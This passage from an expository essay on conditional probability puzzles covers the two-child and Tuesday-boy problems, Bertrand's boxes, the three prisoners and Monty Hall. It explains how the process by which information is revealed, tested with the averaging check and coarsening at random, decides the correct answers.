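The wording gives some support to the answer 1/3. "At least one" describes the pair without singling out either child. People who had only met Mr Smith with his son would be more likely to say that they had met his son. The phrase better suits someone who has looked at both children or is answering a question about them. Textbook exercises also conventionally treat the stated condition as the event to condition on, without considering how anyone learned it. Börgers and Nour Eddine compare this to getting the information from an all-knowing oracle, and on that understanding they answer 1/3. When they simulated ten million two-child families, 33.3 per cent of those with at least one boy had two boys.

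Marilyn vos Savant also sought support from real families. She asked readers with exactly two children, at least one of them a boy, to write in, and 35.9 per cent of 17,946 replies reported two boys. But such a survey selects its respondents by the report-if-true process. *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2021) makes this criticism of surveys that seem to confirm 1/3, arguing that the surveys' design reflects the list of cases behind that answer. The replies are evidence of what fraction of such families have two boys, but not of how the information about Mr Smith came to light.

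The mathematics writer Rob Eastaway objects that the parent in these puzzles usually volunteers the information. In his version, the solver meets a parent of two in a shopping mall and asks, "Is at least one of them a boy?" If the parent says yes, Eastaway accepts 1/3. Winkler (2010), in *Conditional Probability and "He Said, She Said"*, thinks that anyone who insists on 1/3 for the bare puzzle has to assume something like a man being required, for reasons unconnected with who he is, to answer yes or no to whether he had at least one son. Winkler calls that "an unlikely scenario, to say the least". Neufeld and Finnestad likewise find it hard to imagine learning that a family has at least one boy without learning something about a particular child.

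Khovanova noticed that the many men who defended 1/3 to her tacitly assumed that a father with a son and a daughter wouldn't bother to mention the daughter. She wondered whether sexism was behind this, though she allowed that it might be a simple mistake. If a father speaks unprompted and mentions only one sex, a = 1 requires exactly this assumption.

Others have treated 1/2 as the default answer. In *The Two-Child Paradox*, Lynch (2011) considers an old friend who turns up on a pier with one of his two children, a boy called Jack. Lynch holds that, without other information, we must assume the friend chose his companion at random, so the other child is a boy with probability 1/2. That assumption is sensible for a walk on a pier but harder to justify for a magazine sentence that mentions no companion or choice.

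One philosophical objection is that the puzzle was never a mathematical problem. Nathan (1986) accused Bar-Hillel and Falk of applying mathematics to "ambiguous informalities", and wanted solvers to check first that a problem has a unique formal solution. Bar-Hillel replied in *How to solve probability teasers* (1989) that real-life problems seldom come with that assurance. A doctor with a test result for twins can't refuse the case just because nobody has formalised it, but she can find out how the laboratory chose its sample.

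"At least one" is some evidence that the speaker knows about both children, but it is not decisive, since Gardner's informant uses the same words after picking a child at random. Under the usual assumptions, 1/3 of two-child families with at least one boy have two boys. But Gardner's question concerned one Mr Smith and left *a* unspecified, so it has no single answer. Calling one reading natural doesn't supply the missing value, and Skeptic can fairly ask to whom it is natural.

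### A boy born on a Tuesday

In March 2010 Gary Foshee presented a new version of the two-children problem at the Gathering 4 Gardner, a conference in honour of Martin Gardner. He said he had two children, one of them a boy born on a Tuesday, and asked for the probability that he had two boys. His answer was 13/27, or about 0.48.

The answer of 13/27 assumes that a birth is equally likely on every day of the week. Each child then has 14 equally likely combinations of sex and day, and two children have 196. In 14 of these, one child is a boy born on a Tuesday and the other is a girl, since the girl can be born on any of seven days and can be older or younger. Two boys have 49 combinations of days, and 13 include a Tuesday, because seven have the older boy born on a Tuesday and seven have the younger, with one combination in both groups. In total, 27 cases include a boy born on a Tuesday, and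 13 of them have two boys.

The statistician Andrew Gelman went through this count in *Hype about conditional probability puzzles* (2010). He then noticed that Foshee had said "one", not "at least one", so he excluded the case in which both boys were born on a Tuesday and changed his answer to 12/26. In a postscript, he agreed with commenters that he should condition on Foshee *saying* he has a boy born on a Tuesday, and that this requires a model of what else Foshee might have said.

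Khovanova works out four such models. The second column of the table gives the probability that a father with two boys reports a son born on a Tuesday, and the third gives the corresponding probability for a father with a boy and a girl.

| What the father has to report | Two boys | One of each | Probability of two boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sex and weekday of a child picked at random | 1/7 | 1/14 | 1/2 |
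| The weekday of a son, picked at random if he has two | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| Whether he has a son born on a Tuesday | 13/49 | 1/7 | 13/27 |
| The sex of a child born on a Tuesday, picked at random if both were | 13/49 | 13/98 | 1/2 |

The first row uses the random-item process. A father of two boys is twice as likely as a father of a boy and a girl to report a son born on a Tuesday, but there are half as many fathers of two boys, so the answer is 1/2. The third row applies the report-if-true process to the whole description "a boy born on a Tuesday". Khovanova's unambiguous version of the puzzle uses this process. You pick a father of two children at random and ask him whether he has a son born on a Tuesday, and he truthfully says yes.

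It seems absurd that a weekday should make any difference. Lynch's derivation shows where the difference comes from. Let p be the probability that a boy fits the extra detail, whether that is a weekday, a birthday or a name, and suppose that one brother's fitting it has no effect on the other's chance. A family with one boy has a boy who fits with probability p. A family with two has at least one who fits with probability 2p − p², because adding the brothers' chances counts the case where both fit twice. The ratio a is therefore p/(2p − p²) = 1/(2 − p), and with k = 2 the formula becomes

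P(two boys) = 1 / (1 + 2/(2 − p)) = (2 − p)/(4 − p).

If every boy fits the description, p = 1 and the answer is 1/3. If the description is "born on a Tuesday", p = 1/7 and the answer is 13/27. Lynch also considers a boy born on a Christmas Day that fell on a Tuesday, for which p is about 0.0004 and the answer is about 0.49995.

As p shrinks, a falls from 1 towards 1/2, its value under the random-item process. Börgers and Nour Eddine compare two brothers to two raffle tickets, since a family with two tickets is more likely to have a winner. When the prize is rare, a family hardly ever wins twice, so two tickets are almost exactly twice as likely to include a winner as one. Asking about a very rare detail is therefore nearly equivalent to picking out one child. Neufeld and Finnestad quote a later paper in which Falk observes that a unique description of a boy is equivalent to seeing him in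 person.

The result appears to lead to a contradiction. The count would be 13/27 for any other day of the week, and every boy was born on some day. Khovanova asks an imaginary opponent what happens if the father mumbles the day. If 13/27 is right whichever day he said, it seems it must also be right for a listener who didn't catch the day, and then for anyone who knows only that he has a son.

The argument fails because the seven groups of families overlap. Of the 196 combinations, 147 include at least one boy and 49 of those have two, so the proportion of two-boy families is 1/3. Sorting these 147 by the weekdays on which sons were born makes seven groups of 27, or 189 entries in all. The extra 42 entries arise because families with two boys born on different days each belong to two groups, while mixed families belong to only one. This double counting raises the proportion of two-boy families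 from 49/147 to 91/189, which is 13/27. Börgers and Nour Eddine point out that, in general, a probability shared by several cases carries over to the whole only if no two cases can both be true.

A father who simply names a day doesn't create this overlap, because he names only one. *Practicing Bayesian Epistemology with “Two Boys” Probability Puzzles* includes a version by Isaac King in which the speaker says he has at least one boy, born on a day he will reveal in five minutes. If he would have mentioned a boy whenever he had one, and names the day of a randomly chosen son if he has two, the probability of two boys is 1/3 both before and after he names the day. This is the second row of the table.

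Names work in the same way as weekdays. If one boy in fifty is called Adam, the probability of two boys in a family with an Adam is 0.4975. But Börgers and Nour Eddine also imagine a government that requires every family with a boy to send one to register for the draft. A father of two arrives with a boy called Adam, so the solver again knows that the family has a boy with that name. If families with two boys flip a coin to decide which one goes, the probability that this father has two boys is only about 0.331. It is lower because an Adam with a brother may have stayed at home, while an Adam who is the only son always goes.

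Extra details can also change the answer in examples that seem to guarantee 1/3. Neufeld and Finnestad repeat an example from Falk, which they find convincing, about meeting the parents of boys in a scout troop. Every such family has at least one boy who joined the scouts, which is a stronger condition than having at least one boy. If one boy in ten joins and brothers decide independently, p = 1/10 and the probability of two boys in a two-child family with a scout is 19/39, or about 0.49. The probability is 1/3 only if every boy joins or if brothers always join together.

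## Averaging over every possible report catches some one-half answers

Several complete models of these puzzles give one half, so that answer alone doesn't show that a solver is wrong. A critic has to find another of the solver's beliefs that is inconsistent with it. Joseph Bertrand found such a belief in 1889, in the passage that introduced his three boxes, and his argument also applies to the other puzzles.

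### Bertrand's argument

Bertrand asked about the mixed box, which has probability 1/3 before anyone opens a drawer. Once a drawer is open, he writes, "Whatever coin one finds, only two cases remain possible" (translation on Bayesian Spectacles). The mixed box remains possible either way, along with the two-gold box if the coin is gold or the two-silver box if it is silver. If the two remaining cases are equally probable, the mixed box now has probability 1/2. Bertrand asked how just opening a drawer could raise the probability from 1/3 to 1/2, and concluded that the reasoning must be wrong.

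The translators' freer version of the passage adds a step that Bertrand left to his readers, that the drawer must show either gold or silver. A solver who knows she will say 1/2 after seeing either metal doesn't need to see the coin. She might as well say 1/2 while the drawer is shut, but at that point she says 1/3.

The rule for adding probabilities makes this exact. The mixed box can show a gold coin or a silver one but not both, so

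P(mixed) = P(gold) × P(mixed | gold) + P(silver) × P(mixed | silver).

The probability before any report is the average of the probabilities after each possible report, weighted by how probable each report is. The *averaging check* tests whether a solver's answers satisfy this equation, which is also called the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. The online entry *conservation of expected evidence*, whose title is a third name for the equation, points out that, as a consequence, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction has to be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

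An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged. If the answer is 1/2 after gold and 1/2 after silver, the average is 1/2 whatever the weights are, so Bertrand could expose the mistake without saying how often gold appears.

A cruder form of the check needs no numbers, because the possible reports cannot all raise a probability or all lower it. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, and her lack of fear as proof too. Accusers who reasoned like that should have been just as sure of her guilt before they saw whether she was afraid.

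Showing that 1/2 is wrong doesn't always establish the right answer. In Bertrand's case it nearly does, because gold and silver are interchangeable in the problem. If the person picks a drawer at random, the mixed box must have the same probability after either metal is seen. These two probabilities average to 1/3, so each must be 1/3.

Bertrand finished the argument differently. He imagined 300 boxes, 100 of each kind, with one drawer open in each. The two-gold boxes always show 100 gold coins, and the number shown by the mixed boxes depends on chance. Bertrand expected a total of fewer than 200 gold coins, so more than half of them would come from two-gold boxes. The freer translation puts the total at about 150, which gives the familiar answer of 2/3.

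### A certain gain for the other side

A solver who fails the averaging check is also incoherent in the betting sense. Suppose she gives the mixed box a probability of 1/3 before the drawer opens and 1/2 after seeing a coin of either metal, and will buy or sell bets at prices that match. A ticket that pays $6 if the box is mixed is worth $2 to her at the start and $3 once she has seen a coin.

A trader buys one such ticket from her for $2. He also sells her two more tickets on the mixed box at $3 each. The first of these sales goes through only if the coin is gold, and the second only if it is silver, so exactly one of them does.

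| Box | Coin shown | Trader's result on the ticket he bought | Trader's result on the ticket he sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gold | Gold | −$2 | +$3 | +$1 |
| Mixed | Gold | +$4 | −$3 | +$1 |
| Mixed | Silver | +$4 | −$3 | +$1 |
| Two silver | Silver | −$2 | +$3 | +$1 |

The trader gains $1 in every row. This is 1/6 of the ticket's face value, and 1/6 is the difference between her two probabilities. He doesn't need to know anything about the boxes that she doesn't know, and unlike the gambler who knew about the loaded die, he can't lose on any opening.

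He doesn't have to arrange the conditional sales in advance either, as long as he knows what she will say. He can buy the first ticket, wait for the drawer to open, and sell her an ordinary ticket for $3 whichever metal appears.

### Downey's objection

The computer scientist Allen Downey thinks Bertrand was "right for the wrong reason". In *Bertrand's Boxes* he agrees that the mixed box still has probability 1/3 after a gold coin is drawn, but in Downey's view it just happens to stay the same. He takes Bertrand's question about how opening a drawer could change a probability to imply that it never can. But drawing a gold coin lowers the probability of the two-silver box from 1/3 to 0 and raises that of the two-gold box from 1/3 to 2/3.

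To show that it need not, he gives each box three drawers. The first box has three gold coins, the second has three silver coins, and the mixed box has two gold and one silver. A randomly chosen drawer always holds gold in the first box and holds gold with probability 2/3 in the mixed box. The probability of choosing the mixed box and finding gold is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and the overall probability of finding gold is 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. The probability that a gold coin came from the mixed box is therefore 2/5, higher than 1/3.

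Downey's calculation stops at the gold coin. The mixed box shows silver with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the all-silver box does so with probability 1/3, so silver appears with probability 4/9 overall. After a silver coin the mixed box has probability (1/9)/(4/9) = 1/4. The two answers average to

5/9 × 2/5 + 4/9 × 1/4 = 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3,

as they should. Gold raises the probability of the mixed box and silver lowers it.

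Bertrand's argument depends on the phrase "whatever coin one finds", which comes before his question about the drawer. He was attacking a solver who thinks every possible coin raises the probability to the same figure. Without that phrase, the question does invite Downey's reading. Downey quotes the phrase in his translation but drops it when he restates the puzzle with a drawer that turns out to contain gold. His example shows that one report can raise the probability of the mixed box, and Bertrand's argument allows that.

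The argument also works on Downey's boxes. Ruling out the impossible box and splitting the probability equally between the other two gives 1/2 after gold and 1/2 after silver, so the average is again 1/2 instead of 1/3. But the argument doesn't give the correct answer of 2/5, because the mixed box has more gold than silver and so the two metals aren't interchangeable.

### Three prisoners and two overlapping reports

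*Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern's paper on when it is safe to strike out the excluded states, discusses the three prisoners problem, which Gardner described in 1959. Two of the prisoners A, B and C will die, and A doesn't know which. He asks the jailer to name one prisoner other than himself who will die. He argues that the answer can't tell him anything about his own chances, because at least one of B and C is bound to die anyway.

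Suppose the jailer names B. If A strikes out the case in which B lives and splits the probability equally between the other two, his own chance of survival rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would also rise to 1/2 if the jailer named C, so A could have reached the same figure without asking. His two possible answers average to 1/2 when they should average to 1/3, so he fails the check, as Bertrand's solver does. A Monty Hall contestant also fails it if she knows that the host will show a goat and gives her own door probability 1/2 whichever door he opens.

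A's argument to the jailer isn't quite sound either. Suppose the jailer prefers to name B and does so whenever B will die. If A hears "B", his chance of survival really is 1/2. If he hears "C", he knows that B will survive and that he will die. The jailer says "B" two times in three, so A's average chance of survival is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. A learns nothing about his own fate from the reply only if the jailer picks at random when B and C will both die.

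Grünwald and Halpern prove that no rule for the jailer can make striking out correct after both of his possible replies. Striking out is correct after a report only if that report was equally probable in every state it leaves open, a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random. "B will die" leaves open that A survives and that C survives. If C survives, the jailer has to say "B", because he won't tell A that A will die. For striking out to be correct after "B", he must also always say "B" when A survives. But then he says "C" only when B survives, so striking out after "C" gives A a 1/2 chance of surviving when the actual chance is 0.

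The same steps prove a more general result. Suppose someone always makes exactly one of two reports, the report they make is always true, and they make each report some of the time. Suppose also that some possible states fit both reports and some fit only one.

1. Take a state that fits only one report, and call that report the first. In that state the first report is certain.
2. If striking out is correct after the first report, that report must also be certain in the states that fit both.
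3. The second report therefore never comes from a state that fits both, so it must sometimes come from a state that fits it alone.
4. The second report is then more probable in some of the states it leaves open than in others, and striking out after it gives a wrong answer.

Striking out can give wrong answers only when the reports overlap. When no state fits more than one report, it is always correct, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other arrangement makes it correct whatever the probabilities. For example, the school principal in effect asked every family whether it had a boy, and no family can truthfully answer both yes and no. The probability of two boys is 1/3 after yes and 0 after no. Three quarters of two-child families would say yes, so the average over the two answers is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, which is the proportion of such families with two boys.

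### Two ways for one half to pass

The proof shows that striking out cannot be correct after both of two overlapping reports, but one half can still be correct after one of them. Suppose the person who opens Bertrand's drawer knows where the coins are and shows gold whenever the box has any. The mixed box then has probability 1/2 after gold and 0 after silver. Gold appears two times in three, so the average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, the mixed box's prior probability. The door-3 host and the jailer who prefers to name B also pass this averaging check, with one half after one report and certainty after the other.

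A solver who defends one half like this must also accept that gold appears in two thirds of openings, because otherwise her answers don't average to 1/3. If she believes instead that gold and silver are equally likely to appear, her answers average to 1/4 and she fails the check.

The other way to pass is to allow a third outcome. Suppose that, instead of opening a drawer, someone tosses a penny to choose between the words "gold" and "silver", and a truthful person who has looked inside the box says whether it contains that metal. The box contains gold with probability 2/3, so the reply "it contains gold" has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The two-gold box and the mixed box are equally likely to produce that reply, so the mixed box has probability 1/2 given that reply. The same holds for "it contains silver". In the remaining third of cases, the box lacks the chosen metal, so it can't be the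 mixed one.

The solver can now say 1/2 after a report of either metal, as Bertrand's solver did, and pass. The last column of this table shows the trader's result from making the same bets at the new prices.

| Process | Report | Probability of report | Mixed box, given report | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows gold whenever possible | Gold | 2/3 | 1/2 | +$1 |
| Shows gold whenever possible | Silver | 1/3 | 0 | −$2 |
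| Penny chooses the metal | "It contains gold" | 1/3 | 1/2 | +$1 |
| Penny chooses the metal | "It contains silver" | 1/3 | 1/2 | +$1 |
| Penny chooses the metal | "It doesn't contain that metal" | 1/3 | 0 | −$2 |

When the person shows gold whenever possible, the ticket conditional on silver sells for nothing, so after a silver coin the trader loses the $2 he paid at the start. When the penny chooses the metal and the box lacks it, both sides cancel both conditional sales, and he again loses his $2. Under either process he gains $1 two times in three and loses $2 one time in three, so he breaks even on average. No set of bets would guarantee him a profit, because in each case all the prices come from one complete model.

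The random host in Monty Hall is similar to the penny case. A contestant who chose door 1 gives it probability 1/2 if the host reveals a goat behind door 2, 1/2 if he reveals a goat behind door 3, and 0 if he reveals the car. Each outcome happens a third of the time, so the average is 1/3. If the average leaves out the cases where the host reveals the car, the same contestant seems to make Bertrand's mistake. Grünwald and Halpern describe a general process of this kind, in which someone chooses what to observe without regard to the true state and then observes it accurately. Striking out the excluded possibilities is correct after every report such a process can produce.

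The prisoners problem can also have a third possible report. Suppose a journalist, rather than A, asks the jailer to name someone who will die, and the jailer picks at random between the two condemned men. If he says "B", A's chance of survival is 1/2, because the jailer was equally likely to say "B" whether A or C is the survivor. A's chance is also 1/2 if the jailer says "C", and 0 if he says "A". Each name comes up a third of the time, so these answers average to 1/3. The journalist is therefore right to put A's chance at 1/2 after hearing "B". If A had asked for a name other than his own and heard "B", he should stay at 1/3, provided the jailer chooses at random whenever he has a choice.

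Bertrand's story leaves room for neither way out, because whoever opens the drawer does so blind and every drawer has a coin in it.

### The check turned on the children

The check can count against the textbook answer to the boy-or-girl problem. Suppose a father of two always says either "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl". A solver who follows the textbook gives two boys a probability of 1/3 after the first report and, by the same reasoning, gives two girls a probability of 1/3 after the second. So whichever report she hears, she thinks the probability that the children are the same sex is 1/3, even though it was 1/2 before he spoke.

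Her mistake is the reverse of the one Bertrand attacked, and the trader reverses his bets. He sells her a $6 ticket on "same sex" for $3, then buys an identical ticket from her for $2 after the father speaks. The two payouts cancel, and he keeps $1. He can't make this profit from a solver who says 1/2 after either report.

MathPages' *At Least One Girl* raises the same difficulty with dice. Two dice total seven with probability 1/6. If an honest observer says that at least one die shows a six, 11 of the 36 combinations remain and two of them total seven, which suggests a probability of 2/11. The count is the same for every other number. Since every throw shows at least one of some number, the solver could apparently raise the probability from 1/6 to 2/11 without being told anything.

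MathPages answers by distinguishing a fact from a report of it. On most throws the dice show two different numbers, so two such statements are true, but the observer makes only one. If he chooses between them at random, the probability of a seven is 1/6 after any report.

The textbook answer of 1/3 also passes this check under some reporting rules. MathPages describes 100 fathers of two, each told to say whether he has at least one boy. About 75 report a boy, and 25 of those have two boys, so the probability of same-sex children after that report is 1/3. The other 25 fathers must have two girls, so for them the probability is 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. Under these instructions, a solver who answers one half after "a boy" fails the check.

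| Possible reports | Same sex, after "a boy" | Same sex, after the other report | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A boy" or "a girl", at random if both are true | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Fails |
| "A boy" or "a girl", at random if both are true | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Passes |
| "A boy" whenever true, otherwise "no boys" | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | Passes |
| "A boy" whenever true, otherwise "no boys" | 1/2 | 1 | 5/8 | Fails |

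The second report doesn't have to be "no boys". *Practicing Bayesian Epistemology with "Two Boys" Probability Puzzles* traces the answer 1/3 to the assumption that a parent with at least one boy always asks this puzzle, while a parent of two girls says nothing or asks a different one. Silence counts as a report in the check because the solver learns from it. If the different puzzle is about "at least one girl", a solver who answers 1/3 when a parent following this rule mentions a boy has to answer 1 when the parent mentions a girl.

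In another version, the father can give three possible replies, and 1/3 is correct whether he confirms a boy or a girl. A stranger tosses a penny to decide whether to ask him if he has a boy or if he has a girl. "Yes, a boy" and "yes, a girl" each have probability 3/8, and after either reply the children are the same sex with probability 1/3. "No" has probability 1/4 and means the children are certainly the same sex. The average probability of same-sex children over the three replies is 3/8 × 1/3 + 3/8 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2.

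Names work like the numbers on the dice. Börgers and Nour Eddine remark that naming the boy changes the answer even though everyone knew in advance that he had some name. If every father with a son names exactly one of his sons, the answers after each possible name have to average to 1/3, so they can't all be close to 1/2. The answer of 0.4975 for a family with an Adam comes from a different set of reports, in which a father with at least one son says whether he has a son called Adam. About 2.7 per cent of these fathers would say yes. For the rest, the probability of two boys falls to about 0.329, and the average over both replies is again 1/3.

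For Mr Smith, then, the check rules out 1/3 with one list of possible reports and 1/2 with another. The list is part of the reveal process, which Gardner's sentence leaves out. Bertrand's readers could work out the list themselves, because the coin in a drawer has to be either gold or silver.

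## Why coherence cannot decide between two complete models

Bertrand's solver failed the averaging check because her answers contradicted one another. A solver whose list of possible reports allows the answer one half passes it. If her model is complete, no series of coherence checks, however long, will reveal that her list is wrong, even if it is. The proof takes only a few lines.

### Relations that hold in every model

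A pure consistency check tests whether someone's answers satisfy a relation that holds in every probability model. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1. Bayes' rule and the averaging equation also hold in every model, because they follow from the axioms and the definition of conditional probability.

Suppose a solver has a probability for every combination of state and report, and calculates all her answers from that model without arithmetic errors. Her answers will satisfy any relation that holds in every model, even one that a critic designs after studying everything she has said so far. A thousand such checks reveal no more than one does, because she was certain to pass them all.

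The proof does not depend on whether the model is true. A solver with the right model and a solver with a wrong one both pass every pure test, so a critic who sees only the results can't tell them apart. A test that passed one and failed the other would have to use a relation that is false in some probability model, so it would not be pure. This holds whether the answers come from a person or a language model.

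### Two contestants under questioning

Suppose Rachel believes Monty Hall is a random host and Stephen believes he is a standard host. Both have picked door 1, and both give each door a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. A critic asks them the same questions.

| Question | Rachel | Stephen | Relation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a goat behind door 3, is the car behind door 2? Is it somewhere else? | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | The two add up to 1 |
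| Will the host show a goat behind door 3? Will he do so with the car behind door 2? | 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3 | The second is no larger than the first |
| After that goat, would switching win? Would sticking lose? | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 2/3 | Rewording changes nothing |
| How probable is that goat if the car is behind door 1, 2 or 3? | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1, 0 | Bayes' rule gives back the first answer |
| What is the average probability of door 2 over all reports? | 1/3 | 1/3 | It equals the starting probability |

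Rachel averages over four possible reports. She expects a report of a goat behind door 2 in a third of games, a goat behind door 3 in another third, and the car behind each of those doors in a sixth. Her probabilities that the car is behind door 2 after these reports are 0, 1/2, 1 and 0, so her average is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/3. Stephen expects only the two goat reports, each in half of games, and his average is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

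The fourth row requires likelihoods, the probability of the report in each state. The two contestants differ in only one of them. If the car is behind door 2, Stephen thinks the host has to open door 3, while Rachel thinks he would have opened door 2 half the time and exposed the car. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3 with Stephen's numbers and 1/2 with Rachel's, and both calculations are correct. Stating the likelihoods shows that their answers differ because they disagree about how the host chooses a door, but it doesn't settle which of them is right about the host.

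Rachel's answers are consistent, but the question does expose a contradiction in the answers of some other people who say 1/2. Someone might say 1/2 and also say that the host never exposes the car and picks at random when he can reveal either of two goats. Those claims about the host imply likelihoods of 1/2 and 1, from which 2/3 follows, so they contradict her answer of 1/2.

### The naive and the sophisticated space

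Rachel and Stephen agree about where the car may be. Grünwald and Halpern call the set of states, here the three positions of the car, the *naive space*. Their *sophisticated space* is the set of pairs of a state and a report that could be made in that state. Rachel and Stephen disagree only about the probabilities of these pairs, so questions about the car alone, asked before any door opens, would not reveal their disagreement.

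Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, draws the corresponding distinction between an event occurring and someone observing it. Striking out states in the naive space ignores that distinction, but there are practical reasons for doing it. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. It already has 2¹⁰⁰ states to consider before anyone lists the things it might be told, such as "at least 7 people have the disease".

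Sometimes nobody can list all the messages that might have been received. In a problem that Grünwald and Halpern take from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost somewhere in Blue or Red territory. She radios headquarters, which tells her the odds that she is in one particular part of Red territory, given that she is in Red territory, and then the radio fails. Her sophisticated space would have to include everything else headquarters might have said and the probability of each message. Grünwald and Halpern remark that she would hardly have had such a space in mind before the call, and could not have known what form it should take until she heard the reply.

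### The exact condition for striking out

Coarsening at random, or CAR, is the condition under which the naive space is enough. Heitjan and Rubin introduced it in 1991 for statistical data that show only a set of values containing the true one. Let U be the set of states that a report leaves open. Suppose that the report is always true and has a probability above zero. Four statements are then equivalent:

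1. Striking out gives the right answer, so P(w | report) = P(w | U) for every state w in U.
2. Given that the state is in U, the state and the report are independent.
3. P(report | w) = P(report | U) for every state w in U whose probability is not zero.
4. The report is equally probable in any two states in U whose probabilities are not zero.

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, P(w | report) = P(report | w) × P(w) / P(report). A true report can occur only inside U, so P(report) = P(report | U) × P(U). By definition, P(w | U) = P(w) / P(U). Combining these gives

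P(w | report) / P(w | U) = P(report | w) / P(report | U).

The left side is 1 exactly when the right side is, so statements 1 and 3 are equivalent. Statement 2 is statement 3 written in terms of independence. Statement 3 makes the report's probability the same throughout U, which is statement 4. Conversely, if the report's probabilities in the separate states are all equal, then P(report | U) equals each of them, because it is their average.

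Jaeger gives the example of a doctor who carries out a second test only on patients whose first test was positive. If the first test is negative, the record is certain to read "first test negative, second not done", whatever the second test would have shown. Coarsening at random (CAR) therefore holds, even though the first result determines whether the doctor does the second test.

For a goat behind door 3, statement 4 means that q = r. Rachel's host satisfies statement 4 for every report he can make. The door-3 host satisfies it when he opens door 3 but not when he opens door 2, and the standard host doesn't satisfy it for either door. So only some complete models have CAR, and a solver who strikes out and shares equally relies on it whether or not she has heard of it.

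The condition depends on what the solver knows as well as on the host. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, describe three states and three reports, each of which narrows the possibilities to a different pair of states. The true state is always in two of the pairs, and each of those two is reported half the time. Their slides, *Algorithmic + Geometric characterization of CAR (Coarsening at Random)*, connect this process with a "forgetful quizplayer".

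Suppose a contestant picks a door at random, a standard host opens door 3 to show a goat, and she then forgets which door she picked. If the car is behind door 1, the host always opens door 3 when she picked door 2, and does so half the time when she picked door 1. He therefore opens door 3 with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and the same is true if the car is behind door 2. For her, the correct probability is therefore 1/2 for each closed door. If she remembered picking door 1, it would be 2/3 for door 2.

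Gill and Grünwald note that a biased coin can destroy the CAR property in a process like hers. If the host always preferred the higher-numbered of two goats, then after he opened door 2 the car would be twice as likely to be behind door 3 as behind door 1. They expect CAR to be very rare in practice outside processes that, like the random host, choose what to look at without regard to the true state. That is a judgement about which processes are likely to exist, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

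### What a record of reports can rule out

If the number of states is finite, no record of reports, however long, can refute CAR on its own. Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) proved in *Coarsening at random* that any distribution of reports fits some model that satisfies CAR, and they summed this up as "CAR is everything".

Suppose 100 patients start a drug trial. Of these, 40 drop out, 45 finish and improve, and 15 finish without improving. In one model, every patient had a 40 per cent chance of dropping out, whether or not they improved. This model satisfies CAR and implies that 75 per cent of the patients improved. In another model, no dropout improved, so only 45 per cent of the patients did. Both models give the trial's records the same probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern mention an actual study in which physicians judged that the effect on dropouts was very different from the effect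 on patients who stayed.

Every outcome in this trial occurs among the patients who finish, so any model that fits the records must give every outcome a positive probability. In the Monty Hall problem, by contrast, seeing a goat never reveals where the car is. Grünwald and Halpern point out that in such cases a CAR model may fit only by giving probability zero to states that everyone thought possible, and they answer the slogan with "sometimes CAR is nothing".

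Suppose the contestant picks door 1 in many games, the host opens door 2 half the time and door 3 half the time, and nobody ever sees the car. A car behind door 1 fits both of these reports, but a car behind door 2 or door 3 fits only one. By the earlier proof about two overlapping reports, CAR can hold for both only if the car is always behind door 1 or never behind it.

Only two kinds of CAR model remain, and either would produce the record. In one, the car is always behind door 1 and the host chooses a door at random. In the other, the car is behind door 2 half the time and door 3 half the time, and the host opens the only door he can.

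Neither model makes one half the correct answer. After door 3 is opened to show a goat, the car is certainly behind door 1 under the first model and certainly behind door 2 under the second. Someone who knows that each door started with a 1/3 chance can reject both models. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a contestant who strikes out the opened door after seeing either goat, in a game where the car is never revealed. It shows only that the record isn't enough to prove her wrong without the starting probabilities.

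Gill and Grünwald use the stricter definition of CAR from the 1997 paper, which also covers states of probability zero. That definition excludes the second model, because two different reports would each have to be certain when the car is behind door 1.

The 1997 theorem also has limits. Cator's *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption* (2004) considers patients who each see a doctor once in a period and learn only whether a disease has begun. It shows that CAR then requires the dates of visit and onset to be independent. If they are, the proportion of patients who come in the first half of the period and are already ill, multiplied by the proportion who come in the second half and are still healthy, is at most 1/16. If each proportion were 40 per cent, the product would be 0.16, and the data would refute CAR.

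The finite theorem requires that any set of states can be treated as a possible report, but a visit to the doctor can only place the onset before or after a date. Cator adds that even in this example, data can sometimes reject CAR but can never verify it.

### Equal fit and different missing values

Statisticians call the CAR condition *missing at random* when the incomplete report is a record with some entries blank. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) start from a model in which the missing values affect whether they go missing. They keep the model's probabilities for everything observed, but fill the blanks with the values it would predict from the observed entries, ignoring which entries are missing.

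The two versions can differ on every missing value and still fit the observed data equally well, because the fit depends only on the part of the model they share. For any given record, the probabilities of all the ways to fill in its blanks add up to 1, whichever predictions the statistician uses.

The example comes from a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, a month before the December 1990 plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. The government counted anyone who stayed at home as a no, so what mattered was the proportion who favoured independence and would also vote. About 69 per cent said yes to both questions, but many others answered "don't know" to at least one. If every "don't know" meant yes, the figure would be about 90 per cent.

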